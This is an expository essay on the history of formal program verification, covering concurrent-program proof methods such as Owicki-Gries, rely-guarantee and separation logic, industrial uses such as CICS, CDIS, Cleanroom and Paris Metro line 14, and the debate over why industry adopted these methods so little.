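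Auxiliary variables usually record the history of a run or how far a process has got, but programmers have no rule for choosing which ones to add. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who published an essentially equivalent method in 1977, preferred assertions that refer directly to each process's current position in its code. He defended this choice in *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control*. With either approach, the proof of one process has to refer to the progress of another.

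### What the proofs assume about the machine

Both examples treat x := x + 1 as atomic, but many machines read x, add 1 and write the result back as separate actions. If both processes read 0 before either writes, x ends at 1 instead of 2. Owicki and Gries therefore put such assignments inside a special statement that makes them atomic. They also gave the rule that if each assignment refers to at most one variable that another process can change, and refers to it only once, then only single reads and writes of memory have to be atomic.

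The method still assumes that every process sees a write as soon as it happens, but modern processors often delay writes. Suppose x and y start at 0. One process performs x := 1 and then copies y into r, while another performs y := 1 and then copies x into s. If writes take effect at once, r and s cannot both end as 0, because whichever copy happens last comes after both writes and reads a 1. With delayed writes, both can be 0. Abe therefore calls the original logic unsound for modern memory models and repairs it by giving each process its own version of every shared variable in the assertions. As in Hoare's example of the largest storable number, the error is in the trusted base.

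### Counting the checks

Suppose that n processes each have k atomic steps in a row. Each process has k + 1 assertions, one before every step and one at the end. The programmer must check each of the nk steps against the (n − 1)(k + 1) assertions of the other processes, so the number of interference checks is

n(n − 1)k(k + 1).

For the two additions, n = 2 and k = 1, which gives the four checks above. The table compares the Owicki-Gries method on larger cases with an older extension of Floyd's method, in which the programmer writes an assertion for every combination of positions the processes can be in. The older method's formula comes from Hannemann and Bredereke.

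| | 2 processes of 10 steps | 10 processes of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of single steps | 20 | 100 |
| Interference checks | 220 | 9,900 |
| Checks in the older method | 220 | about 236 billion |
| Possible orders of the steps | 184,756 | about 2 × 10⁹² |

With two processes, the Owicki-Gries method saves no work over the older method, but with ten it allows a proof that would otherwise be impossible, though the proof is still long. The steps counted here are those in the program text, so a loop does not need new checks each time it repeats.

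Most of the checks are trivial, because most steps don't change any variable that the assertion mentions. Owicki and Gries illustrate this with a program that finds the first positive number in an array. One process searches the even positions and another searches the odd ones. Each records the position of the positive number it finds in a variable, evenTop or oddTop, whose initial value is just past the end of the array. The even process stops when its current position i satisfies i ≥ min(evenTop, oddTop). In the odd process, only the assignment to oddTop can affect the even process's assertions, and only this stopping condition mentions oddTop. That assignment never raises oddTop, so it can't raise the minimum, and the condition stays true. The same argument works with the two processes swapped.

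Software can now do the routine part. Abe checked every derivation in the 2025 paper with the automatic verifier Boogie. Finding assertions that stay true while the other processes run is harder, and *New Lace and Arsenic* (2015) describes it as "tricky". *Using Hoare logic in a process algebra setting* (2019) excludes shared variables from its logic, on the grounds that interference-freedom proofs would make the logic considerably less useful.

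The method also contained a mistake. To prove that a parallel program terminates, Owicki and Gries required that no process increase the termination measure of another process's loop. In 1990 Apt, Olderog and Frank de Boer found a simple program that passes this test but can run for ever. As Apt and Olderog explain, the proof that a measure decreases uses its own assertions, and nobody had been checking those for interference. The gap went unnoticed for fourteen years, even though the method was meant to prevent this kind of oversight. Adding the assertions to the checks fixed the problem, and the termination proofs in the original paper turned out to be valid.

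### Changing one process

If B changes from x := x + 2 to x := x + 3, A's proof no longer works, even though A's code stays the same. A's precondition, which was x = 0 or x = 2, has to become x = 0 or x = 3, and its postcondition has to become x = 1 or x = 4.

In a program with ten processes of ten steps each, replacing one process means redoing 1,980 of the 9,900 interference checks. Half of these check the new steps against the other processes' assertions, and half check the other processes' steps against the new assertions. If a check fails, the programmer may have to weaken an assertion in one of the other nine processes, prove that process again, and check its new assertions against the steps of every other process.

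Apt and Olderog call the Owicki-Gries method non-compositional. With a compositional method, a programmer could prove the whole program correct from the specifications of its parts, but Owicki-Gries also requires the code and proof of every process. A programmer therefore cannot use it when some of the processes are unknown, and anyone trying to prove something about an AI system that acts among other agents faces the same problem.

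This undermines the main advantage of refinement. In a sequential program, `x := x + 2` and `x := x + 1; x := x + 1` have the same effect, so either can replace the other. But if x starts at 0 and another process copies x into y at the same time, y ends as 0 or 2 with the single assignment and can also end as 1 with the pair. Preconditions and postconditions describe only the start and end of a run, but other processes can read the values in between.

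### Rely and guarantee conditions

The British computer scientist Cliff Jones thought Owicki-Gries was unacceptable as a way of developing programs. In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), he objected that a team could finish all its components and only then fail the interference test, because of a wrong assumption it had already built on. He proposed writing the assumptions about interference into each process's specification from the beginning.

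Besides a precondition and postcondition, a specification then has a rely condition, which describes how other processes may change the shared variables, and a guarantee condition, which limits how this process may change them. Both relate the values before a change to the values after it. For example, t′ ≤ t means a change never increases t. Processes can run together if each one's guarantee implies the rely conditions of all the others.

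Jones applied this to a search for the first array element that passes some test. Several processes share a variable t, the lowest successful position found so far. Each process relies on the others never to raise t and never to change the part of the array it is searching. Each guarantees that it will change t only by lowering it to a position whose element passes the test. The guarantees imply the rely conditions, and Jones could prove this before writing any process's code. He then developed two programs from the same starting point, one with a process for every array element and another with two processes, as in Owicki and Gries's version.

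In the earlier example of ten processes with ten steps each, this reduces the number of checks from 9,900 to 300 if each process has one rely and one guarantee condition. The 300 consist of 90 comparisons of one process's guarantee condition with another's rely condition, 110 checks that an assertion survives whatever its process's rely condition allows, and 100 checks that a step keeps its process's guarantee. A programmer can also replace a process with any other that meets the same four-part specification, without redoing the other processes' proofs.

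However, someone has to find suitable conditions, which describe the other processes less exactly than their code does. A rely condition must cover any number of steps by the others, so it cannot express that another process will add 1 to x exactly once. The program that adds 1 twice therefore still needs auxiliary variables. Apt and Olderog think the approach may be as difficult in practice as proving interference freedom.

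Jones acknowledged that two examples "do not make a development method" and that he could not yet handle deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever. The problem he had complained about could also return. When he replaced t with the smaller of two variables, one for each process, he had to prove again that the processes could run together, because the new version relied on facts about those variables that he could not express in terms of t. Rely-guarantee reasoning has remained a research subject since. *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (2016) recast the conditions in a more general algebra, and *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (2025) deals with constructs that programmers have been able to reason about in sequential programs since the 1970s.

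### Deriving concurrent programs

Owicki and Gries used their theory to check finished programs. In their 1999 book *On a Method of Multiprogramming*, the Dutch computer scientists Wim Feijen and Netty van Gasteren used it to derive programs. They start with assertions that the program must satisfy but does not yet, and use the proof obligations to work out which statements are missing.

A small case in this style has a process A that stores a value F in y and a process B that prints y. B must not print too early, so the programmer writes the assertion y = F in front of the print statement. Nothing B does can make it true, so B has to wait for a signal. The programmer adds a variable d, which is false at the start, makes B wait until d is true, and requires the invariant

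d ⇒ y = F.

When B stops waiting, d is true, and the invariant gives y = F. Some process has to set d, and the invariant determines when. The assignment d := true preserves the invariant only if y = F already, so A must set y first:

```
A: y := F; d := true
B: await d; print y
```

Neither of A's steps can make y = F false, so B's assertion is also free from interference. The calculation determined the order of A's two assignments, which a programmer could easily get wrong by guessing.

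This restores Dijkstra's order of work, because an interference check that fails during the derivation shows the programmer what to add next instead of invalidating a finished design. But the programmer still has to think of d and develop all the processes together, so the method is no more compositional than before.

The method also leaves out progress. If the programmer forgets to write d := true, B waits forever, but every proof obligation above still holds because B never prints too early. The book's formal theory covers only what a program must never do. *Extending the theory of Owicki and Gries with a logic of progress* later added rules for proving that a process eventually moves on.

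### Dividing up the memory

Another way to reduce interference is for processes to share fewer variables. In 1978 Hoare proposed a language in which processes share none and communicate only by sending messages. Their proofs still had to be compared. Apt and Olderog describe a proof system for the language in which the programmer must show that the assertions around each matching pair of send and receive commands are compatible. One of the first correctness proofs published with that system contained an error.

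Concurrent separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn and Stephen Brookes developed in the early 2000s, allows processes to share memory but tracks which process may use each part. They won the 2016 Gödel Prize for it. Its new connective, written P ∗ Q, means that P and Q hold for separate parts of memory. If {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂} are correct, then running S₁ and S₂ in parallel takes P₁ ∗ P₂ to Q₁ ∗ Q₂.

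For example, if two processes each sort half of an array, each process's proof mentions only its own half. Neither process may touch memory outside the part its proof describes, so there are no interference checks. This also handles the problem of one variable with two names, because P ∗ Q is false if P and Q describe the same memory location.

The programmer protects data shared between processes with a lock and attaches an invariant to the lock. The invariant holds when a process takes the lock. That process may break the invariant while working, but must restore it before releasing the lock. Other processes cannot access the data while the lock is held, so their proofs need only the invariant, not the code that runs during that time.

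In return, the programmer has to track the ownership of every piece of memory throughout the program. Even with a lock, a proof that two processes each adding 1 to a shared counter bring the total to 2 still needs auxiliary variables. The basic logic also does not cover programs that, for speed, let several processes change the same memory without locks. For those programs, researchers have gone back to describing interference explicitly, and *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) cites half a dozen papers that combine separation logic with Jones's rely and guarantee conditions.

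## What happened when companies used these methods

Few companies derived programs the way Dijkstra and Morgan taught. Most adopted only the formal specification and wrote their code from it in the usual way. Some checked existing code, and a few, mainly in railways, used software to refine specifications into code.

### Specification with little proof: IBM's CICS

By 1982 the ten or so people planning the next version of IBM's CICS no longer fully understood the product. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed the team ten years later for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993). They report that the code, which dated from 1968, had become a patchwork of modules in several languages, and that its specification was unmanageably large and imprecise. CICS ran at some 30,000 installations and brought IBM about $2.3 billion in 1989.

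The CICS product manager heard Hoare give a talk, and by the end of 1981 IBM's laboratory at Hursley in England had a contract with Hoare's group at Oxford. Researchers at Oxford were developing Z, a specification notation based on set theory. A Z specification describes a module's state and how each operation may change it. IBM's programmers specified modules in Z, wrote the algorithms in a notation based on Dijkstra's guarded commands, and then coded them by hand.

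Their main trial was CICS/ESA 3.1, released around 1990 with 268,000 lines of new or modified code. The team specified 37,000 of these lines fully in Z and another 11,000 partly. They did very little proof because they thought it would take too long. Finney (1998), in *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*, found that most of the specifications had no formal connection to the designs and code that followed. The trial therefore tested formal specification, but provides little evidence about derivation or refinement.

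IBM counted the problems found per thousand lines of code at seven stages, from the first design to the first eight months of customer use. People found more problems in the code with Z specifications during early design and fewer in the later stages. Customers reported about 60% fewer problems in that code than in the other code. IBM estimated that Z had saved 9% of the release's development cost. Jones and Thomas regard the stage-by-stage figures as strong evidence that formal specification exposes errors earlier, when they are cheaper to fix.

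Finney is much less impressed. The published graph has no scale on its vertical axis. IBM did not make clear whether it compared the 37,000 lines with the rest of the new code or with the whole product, including old modules that customers had been using for years. The team did not choose the Z modules at random, and rewriting a troublesome module should reduce its faults whatever notation the programmers use. IBM estimated the 9% from the programmer days saved on fixing problems, and seems to have left out the time spent learning Z and writing the specifications.

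The 9% saving is also suspiciously large. The 37,000 lines were only about 14% of the new or modified code. If cost was roughly proportional to the number of lines, Z would have had to cut the cost of those lines by about two-thirds to save 9% on the whole release. Craigen and colleagues, who counted the cost of training, judged the overall effect on cost to be neutral.

Visitors in 1992 found that Z had not spread beyond the CICS group, apart from one small experiment. Jones and Thomas attribute its later disappearance from Hursley to staff changes. Some of its few supporters in the laboratory moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers took over. One fairly senior manager said "I hate mathematics" when told that Z was only mathematical notation.

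Training at Hursley had also been haphazard. Before the Oxford contract, individuals from any project could sign up for IBM's course on VDM, an older specification method from IBM's Vienna laboratory, so no team had enough people who knew it. IBM's laboratory in Böblingen, Germany, instead sent most of its active programmers in project groups. They spent two weeks on lectures and exercises, then a week specifying a simplified version of their own product.

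### A whole system specified: CDIS

Martyn Thomas, who co-founded the British software company Praxis and co-wrote the history with Jones, recalls that Praxis formally specified the behaviour of whole systems, while most companies specified only small critical components. Praxis's largest early test of this approach was CDIS, which shows London's air-traffic controllers information about arrivals, departures, weather and airport equipment.

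Praxis wrote a VDM specification while preparing its bid, which revealed more than 100 points that the customer had to clarify. The contract was worth more than the company's annual turnover, and Praxis promised to repair any major fault free of charge for five years. It delivered nearly 200,000 lines of C in 1992. The work took roughly 15,500 person-days, with about 8% spent on the specification and 10% on the design.

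For the more critical modules of CDIS, Praxis planned to refine the specification formally into a design. This failed because the design was structured differently from the specification. The developers could refine the data, but many of the specified operations had no obvious counterpart in the design. They therefore wrote a new formal description of each module and did not prove that it matched the specification. They attempted proofs only for the software that ran the local network, and these revealed a timing problem that, according to Finney, testing would have missed.

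Praxis then did something unusual and gave its fault records to outside researchers. Programmers had worked from formal designs for some modules and informal designs for others, so Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, could compare the two. Finney gives these figures from the study:

| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 102,000 | about 78,000 |
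| Changes due to faults before delivery, per thousand lines | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults found in unit testing, per module | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes after delivery, per thousand lines | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, the two kinds of code needed about the same number of changes. In the two years after delivery, the informally designed code needed almost three times as many changes relative to its size.

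Even so, the researchers found no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code. Praxis had concentrated formal design on the critical modules and given those to its best developers. The informally designed code included the user interface, where people notice faults quickly. Praxis had also tested the system thoroughly, running every statement at least once.

Another limitation of the comparison is that it may miss a benefit of formal methods. It separates modules by how Praxis designed them, but Praxis had formally specified the core functions of the whole system before designing any of them. The researchers found that all the code, however it was designed, had an unusually simple structure with few connections between modules, and they suspected that the specification was the reason. If so, the informally designed modules benefited from formal methods too.

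The customer was satisfied, and CDIS failed so rarely that after a few years Praxis had to retrain the operators in how to restart it. Praxis kept using formal methods and combined them with SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that is easier to analyse. *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* (Hall, 2007) reports that defects in Praxis's projects fell from 0.75 per thousand lines of code in 1992 to less than 0.1 from 1999 onwards. These are the company's own figures, and Hall had been the technical architect of CDIS. The systems were also quite different from one another, so the figures show a trend but do not isolate its cause. Praxis and its successor later built Tokeneer, a demonstration system for the US National Security Agency, and iFACTS, another air-traffic system.

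### Proof in people's heads: Mills and Cleanroom

Harlan Mills introduced mathematical reasoning about programs to IBM's Federal Systems Division in the early 1970s, a decade before the CICS contract. He persuaded the division's director to attend the first course, so no lower-level manager could claim to be too busy. Participants had to pass the course, and most of the division's development engineers eventually took it.

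In the early 1980s Mills and his colleagues turned this approach into a process called Cleanroom. Programmers write down what each piece of their code should compute, and the team meets to check that it does. Suppose a piece of code should replace x by its absolute value, and consists of the statement "if x < 0 then x := −x". The team asks whether −x is the right answer when x is negative, and whether leaving x alone is right otherwise. The programmers do not test or debug their own code. A separate group then tests the program on inputs that reflect how customers will use it, and estimates its reliability from the failures.

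Cleanroom partly follows Dijkstra's order of work, since programmers break a function down into smaller ones and check each step before moving on. But they do the proofs in their heads, and on the best-known project nobody wrote one down. Its developers said they settled most questions in seconds and a few in hours.

In 1987, IBM used Cleanroom to build a program that reorganised badly structured COBOL code. The program had 80,000 lines, of which 52,000 were new or changed, and took 70 person-months to build. IBM recorded 3.4 errors per thousand lines, and maintenance took less than one person-year annually. The team believed they could not have finished the program without Cleanroom. However, they were strong in compiler technology and included a mathematician with a doctorate, and no other team built the same product by conventional means for comparison.

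NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center compared its trials of Cleanroom with a baseline. The first project, a 40,000-line program for working out which way a satellite was pointing, had half the usual number of changes, three-quarters of the usual errors and nearly twice the usual productivity. Two later projects, of 20,000 and 150,000 lines, also had fewer changes and errors, but their productivity was no better than normal. NASA also used a diluted version of the method that relied more on careful code reading than on verification.

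Craigen and colleagues could not tell how much of Cleanroom's success came from its mathematics and how much from team reviews, incremental development or statistical testing. By 1992 IBM had set up a 15-person centre to promote Cleanroom and had trained hundreds of employees, but Craigen and colleagues remarked in their survey that it had "hardly spread quickly".

### Close to textbook derivation: the transputer

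The industrial project that came closest to deriving a program from its specification was the design of a chip. In 1986 the British company Inmos began work on the T800 transputer, a processor with a built-in unit for arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. Such units are notoriously prone to design errors, and testing this one was going to take months, so Inmos started a formal development alongside the conventional one.

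According to Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Verification and Formal Methods*, the developers first translated the international standard for this kind of arithmetic from English into Z, and found ambiguities in it. They then used Hoare's logic to check an existing arithmetic package against the Z version. This after-the-fact verification revealed errors in rounding and remainders that very few test inputs would have exposed. Finally, they turned the corrected package into microcode, the chip's lowest-level instructions, by applying algebraic laws that define when one program may replace another.

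The formal development finished at least three months before the conventional one, and Inmos estimated at the time that each month of delay cost $1 million. This is better evidence about speed than IBM's 9%, because two teams worked on the same problem at the same time. But it is only one comparison, and a published standard already defined what the component should do, an advantage that few programs have.

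Users later found two bugs in the microcode, both from steps that the algebraic laws didn't cover. One came from the program that translated the result into the chip's assembly code, and the other from somebody optimising that code by hand.

### Proving code that already exists

The American company Westinghouse wrote about 100,000 lines of protection software for the Sizewell B reactor. The British analysts had to translate the specification documents by hand and write a program to convert the code into a language that their analysis tool, MALPAS, could read. They also had to work out the components' preconditions and postconditions from the code up. The analysis cost £7 million, or about £70 a line, on top of the cost of writing the software.

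Canada's nuclear regulator held up the licence for the Darlington power station near Toronto because it lacked confidence in the software for the station's two emergency shutdown systems. Starting in August 1989, teams compared the finished code with mathematical specifications. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each system, and the station received its licence for full power in February 1990.

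The Paris railways also tried verifying software after it was written, then switched to a different approach. SACEM, a system that controls train speeds on one of the city's busiest commuter lines, went into service in 1988. It shortened the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two, which avoided the need to build another line. To check its software, engineers wrote assertions for each procedure by hand, following Hoare, and later confirmed them by specifying the procedures again in a newer notation called B.

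Craigen and colleagues report 120,000 hours of work for 9,000 lines of verified code, or about 13 hours a line. Woodcock and colleagues put the verified code at about 13,000 lines, which would mean about nine hours a line. The work found bugs, including some that affected safety. But the lead manufacturer, GEC Alsthom, called Hoare's method "very cumbersome" and concluded that refining the software from a specification during development would be more efficient.

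### Refinement at scale: Paris Metro line 14

The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had begun Z at Oxford, then designed the B method to turn specifications into code. A B module has variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. For a metro train, the invariant might require the doors to be closed whenever the train is moving. The developer proves that every operation preserves the invariant, then refines the module step by step, as when the bag of numbers became a total and a count, and proves each step correct. Software translates the last version, which uses a simple subset of the notation, into a language such as Ada. Another program, Atelier B, generates all the proof obligations and tries to prove them.

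RATP, the Paris transport authority, chose B for line 14, the city's first fully automatic metro line, which opened in October 1998. Woodcock and colleagues reproduce Abrial's figures for it and for a driverless shuttle at the city's Roissy airport:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1998 | 2007 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
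| Proved automatically | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Person-months spent on the other proofs | 7.1 | 4.6 |

On line 14, people had to guide the software through about 2,250 proofs. At roughly 300 proofs a month, this took about seven person-months, which is very little for a system of this size but does not include writing the 115,000 lines of B. The developers skipped unit testing and tested only larger parts of the system.

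*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that nobody found a bug in this software after the proof was complete, either in later testing or in more than twenty years of operation. According to CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), the software was still controlling trains when the line was extended that year. CLEARSY supports the B tools commercially, so it has an interest in reporting success. But line 14 was carrying about 350,000 passengers a day without drivers by the late 2000s, so a serious software failure would have been hard to hide.

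Line 14 therefore shows that refinement has worked on a large project. But the developers chose carefully where to use B, applying it only to the safety-critical third of the software. In each part of the system, that software is a single sequential program that repeats every 350 milliseconds and that nothing may interrupt. This kept the proved code free of the interference that Owicki and Gries had to reason about, although the trains, the trackside equipment and the central controller still had to exchange information.

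The proofs did not solve the problem of getting the requirements right. At Roissy, the developers started from a similar shuttle in Chicago and had to change the requirements documents because more of the new system's computers were beside the track. The team discovered problems caused by these changes only while building the B model. On another French project, a speed-control system for the national railways, the team left out part of the proof to meet its deadlines.

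The method also needed money before it could work at this scale. RATP, the national railways and a transport research institute backed a five-year, €3 million programme that turned a prototype into a tool fit for line 14, according to a presentation from Atelier B (2021).

### What became of B

While use of Z declined at Hursley, B became routine at Siemens and Alstom, two of the world's main suppliers of metro signalling. Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other lines, including line 4 in Paris (Leuschel, *Programming in B*, 2024). Alstom's equivalent, Urbalis 400, ran on more than 100 metro lines and had a quarter of the market for radio-based train control by 2020. Its suppliers generate more than 300,000 lines of Ada for it from B. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) reports that one real controller has about 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 proof obligations,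 almost six times as many obligations as line 14.

RATP also remained committed to formal methods, and *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) traces their use there from SACEM onwards. The European standard for railway software now recommends formal methods for the most critical functions, and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes this recommendation to successes like these.

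Abrial, meanwhile, had become interested in whole systems. Influenced by the refinement calculus books of Morgan and of Back and von Wright, he designed Event-B, in which a model includes the equipment around the software. An event resembles one of Dijkstra's guarded commands, and every event must preserve the invariants. In a railway model, train movements and the signalling software's decisions are both events, and one invariant could be that two trains never occupy the same section of track. Developers begin with a very simple model and refine it by adding details and new events. The final proof covers both the software and its surroundings, but it applies to the real railway only if real trains behave like the ones in the model.

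The European Union funded Rodin, a set of Event-B tools, and then Deploy, a project that tried to get four industrial companies to use them. Deploy's partners included the business-software company SAP and the engineering company Bosch, so the project took refinement well beyond railways. But the clearest later success was on a metro. Lecomte (2016) lists a study of New York's line 7 as the first safety assessment done in Event-B. In 2024 Leuschel still described the safety-critical code developed with B as mostly for railways.

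Leuschel also notes that B now has two other uses, analysing systems and validating data. In data validation, engineers write rules in B and a tool checks whether the data satisfies them, so there is no program to refine.

### Little derivation and weak cost figures

None of these projects had programmers calculating large amounts of ordinary code by hand from weakest preconditions. The transputer project came nearest, but it applied the method to only one component of a chip. Refinement lasted where software generated the proof obligations and proved most of them, but even among enthusiasts, only a minority used it. Woodcock and colleagues surveyed 54 industrial projects that had used formal methods. The share using refinement fell from 33% in the 1990s to 22% in the following decade, though the drop could be due to chance. Over the same period, the share using model checking, in which software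 automatically explores the states a system can reach, rose from 14% to 59%.

Hall thinks refinement is very different from how people design most systems. It assumes that the finished program will have much the same operations as the specification. In practice, a single operation in the specification may be spread across several machines running products bought from other companies. This fits what happened on CDIS. Refinement suits train controllers better, because one supplier writes the critical code from scratch and the program repeats the same cycle of operations.

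The cost compared with ordinary development is less clear. Survey respondents reported better quality in 92% of projects, but gave an opinion on cost for only 10%. Of these, slightly more were said to have cost more than to have cost less. The respondents had chosen formal methods and were willing to fill in a questionnaire, so even the quality figure is probably too favourable.

Companies that did publish numbers often had nothing suitable to compare them with. In the late 1980s, Praxis specified a toolset in Z and wrote about 17 lines of code per person per day for it, compared with the 11 that a standard formula predicted. But the formula did not allow for Praxis's object-oriented language, and Craigen and colleagues called the comparison "relatively meaningless". More recently, a European railway project forecast that formal methods would bring benefits worth five times their cost, but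 a forecast cannot show whether they had paid for themselves on earlier projects.

British Aerospace ran a fairer test in the 1990s. Two teams separately built the same small security device, which sorts messages by their classification. Only one team wrote a formal specification, in VDM, and neither did any proofs. According to Finney, the engineer writing the formal specification asked the customer about 60 questions, compared with about 40 from the other team, and discovered an error condition that the requirements had left out. The conventional team missed it until its finished program failed the other team's tests. The late repair left that program processing 18 characters a second, compared with 250 for the other team's program.

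Excluding training costs, the formal team spent 81% of its budget and the conventional team spent 87%. However, each team had one engineer on each stage, and the two who designed the systems had different levels of experience, which could easily explain the gap.

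## Competing explanations of the limited adoption

People disagree about why industry made little use of these methods. Some blame the profession, the methods themselves, or practical obstacles, while others think ordinary engineering left little need for proof. Only some of these explanations imply that the methods would have been used more widely if proofs had been easier to produce, which matters now that AI systems can write proofs.

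### A sound method and an unwilling profession

Dijkstra thought that the methods worked and that programmers refused to learn them. When some critics said that real-world problems were too messy for proof, he answered in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* that such problems are "those you are left with when you refuse to apply their effective solutions". *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) quotes a 1986 passage in which Dijkstra observed that people understand new things by comparing them with familiar ones, which fails when the new thing is too different. He considered software such a case, and dismissed the comparison between programs and bridges as a confusion caused by the term "software engineering".

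Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who now argues for provably safe AI, also blames hostile opinion. He says that one article, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), set computing back by decades. The article predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to the journal that published it, a manager named Allan Pomerantz wrote that the article had explained why a business like his need not look for proofs of its programs.

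Education was also a problem. Jones and Thomas think the biggest difficulty in the early projects was that few people at the companies had a broad knowledge of theory. A short course could teach people a notation, but not how to describe a system without describing its implementation.

However, companies and governments kept investing in formal methods after 1979. IBM signed its contract with Oxford in 1981. Britain's Alvey Programme spent £350 million on computing research from 1983 to 1987, part of it on formal methods. In 1991 the Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard requiring formal specification and verification of safety-critical software. These examples are all British, so the article may have done more harm in the United States. Nobody can know what would have happened without it, but a setback of "decades" is hard to reconcile with this much investment.

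Companies could also train people when they wanted to. The British telecommunications company STC trained more than 200 engineers in two or three years, but two leaders of its formal methods work left for Praxis after the management changed. In Japan, FeliCa Networks used VDM to specify software for a chip in mobile phones. None of the 50 to 60 people on the project knew VDM at the start. Woodcock and colleagues report that, with a course and an outside consultant, the team found 440 defects in the requirements and specifications, 278 of them directly because they used VDM. The team did no proofs, so its results are not evidence that ordinary programmers could have learned derivation. Still, poor education better explains why companies were slow to start than why some stopped after paying for the training.

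### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone explains a new proof to colleagues, who look for mistakes. If they find none, referees read it, and other mathematicians then restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Errors can still survive for a long time. One published proof of the four-colour theorem went unrefuted for eleven years. An American and a Japanese group proved contradictory results about the same object, exchanged proofs, and could not find the mistake. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only when a third group's proof supported the Americans.

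The critics argued that proofs about programs never go through this process. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Nobody would read such a proof or borrow an idea from it, so people could only believe it blindly. They thought this ruled out verification even for air-traffic control and missiles, where others believed the stakes justified any effort.

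The critics also doubted that success with small programs would carry over to large ones. The specification of a greatest common divisor is short and never changes, but the payroll of the French railways needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and specifications of real systems could change daily. Altering one line can break a program in unforeseen ways. They therefore saw no reason why a proof of the old version should help with the new one.

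One of their objections applies to derivation in particular. They wrote that proving that a program matches its specification is useful only if people arrived at the two independently. A derived program comes from its specification, so it inherits every mistake in the specification. But derivation still prevents the mistakes programmers make when turning a good specification into code.

Dijkstra was replying to a version of the article presented at a conference in 1977. He agreed that mathematicians need to communicate and that long formal proofs convince nobody, but denied that proofs about programs had to be long. He called the critics' assumption of about 66 lines of proof for each line of code a caricature. Researchers were already exchanging much more elegant proofs, and he considered it part of a mathematician's job to find a formulation that keeps the proof short.

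The critics had joked that anyone who ran into the hall to announce a verification would become a social pariah. One of the letter writers in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, a researcher named Maurer, had done almost exactly that. A colleague of Maurer's could not show that a certain sorting program always finishes. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Its position I usually moves back after a swap, so I alone does not measure progress. Maurer was a mile down the highway when the answer came: count U, the number of pairs in the wrong order, including pairs that are not neighbours. Maurer drove back to tell the colleague. The termination measure that works is 2U − I + 99, which falls on every pass:

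| What happens in the pass | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap, then move back | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap at the first position | −1 | +1 | −3 |

But De Millo and colleagues had conceded that people read and discuss proofs about small algorithms. Their objection concerned large systems, where Dijkstra's answer is weaker. Nobody read all 27,800 proofs for Paris line 14, and the engineers relied on software to check them.

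### Machines as readers

Maurer compared a verifier with a compiler. Programmers once translated their programs into machine code by hand, but when compilers began doing this, people stopped reading the machine code and trusted the compiler. Asperti and colleagues make this comparison the centre of their reply to the 1979 article. A proof assistant can check steps that no human would have the patience to read. It can also reuse any theorem it has already accepted, so the enormous length of a proof from first principles, which worried the critics, does not matter in practice.

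By 2009 researchers had used proof assistants to check the four-colour theorem and several other major results. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, is an even better example. It involved so much computation that after three years the referees believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then used proof assistants and eventually obtained a formal proof. The social process failed on this long proof and proof assistants succeeded, which is the reverse of what the critics expected.

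Software testing also suggests that machine-checked proofs can be trusted. Around 2011, researchers ran randomly generated programs through a range of C compilers and found errors in all of them. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a middle section that its developers had verified with machine-checked proofs. After six years of processor time, the researchers had found no case in which that section produced wrong code. A reader cited this result in reply to *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton 2019), which looks back at the 1979 article Lipton co-wrote.

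Lipton has mixed feelings about the article and now defends the narrower claim that a good proof explains why something is true and helps people prove other things. This describes what mathematicians want well, but a railway operator mainly needs to know that its trains will not collide. Lipton also repeats the question "Who proves that the specification is correct?", which a proof checker cannot answer.

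The 1979 article likewise argued that the step from what people want to a program must be informal, because their wants are informal and the program is formal. Maurer accepted this and said that a correctness proof has a formal part and an informal part, neither of which is valid without the other. The problem limits what a proof can guarantee, but it is not a reason to prefer testing, since testers also have to know which answers are right.

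The objection about changing programs has held up best. Maurer replied that a program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and that most of them remain valid if a programmer changes one subroutine carefully. This reply works for sequential programs whose parts have good specifications, but much less well for concurrent programs verified with the Owicki-Gries method, where changing one process can invalidate the proofs of all the others.

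Checking proofs by machine also leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a proof. *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, describes one such dispute. British defence researchers had designed a microprocessor called VIPER, and its promoters advertised it as mathematically proven. A company that had licensed the design sued the Ministry of Defence, claiming that the mathematical work did not justify the advertising. The company went into liquidation before a court could decide the case. Even when a machine can check that each step of a proof follows from the one before, people still have to agree on which theorem would justify the word "proven".

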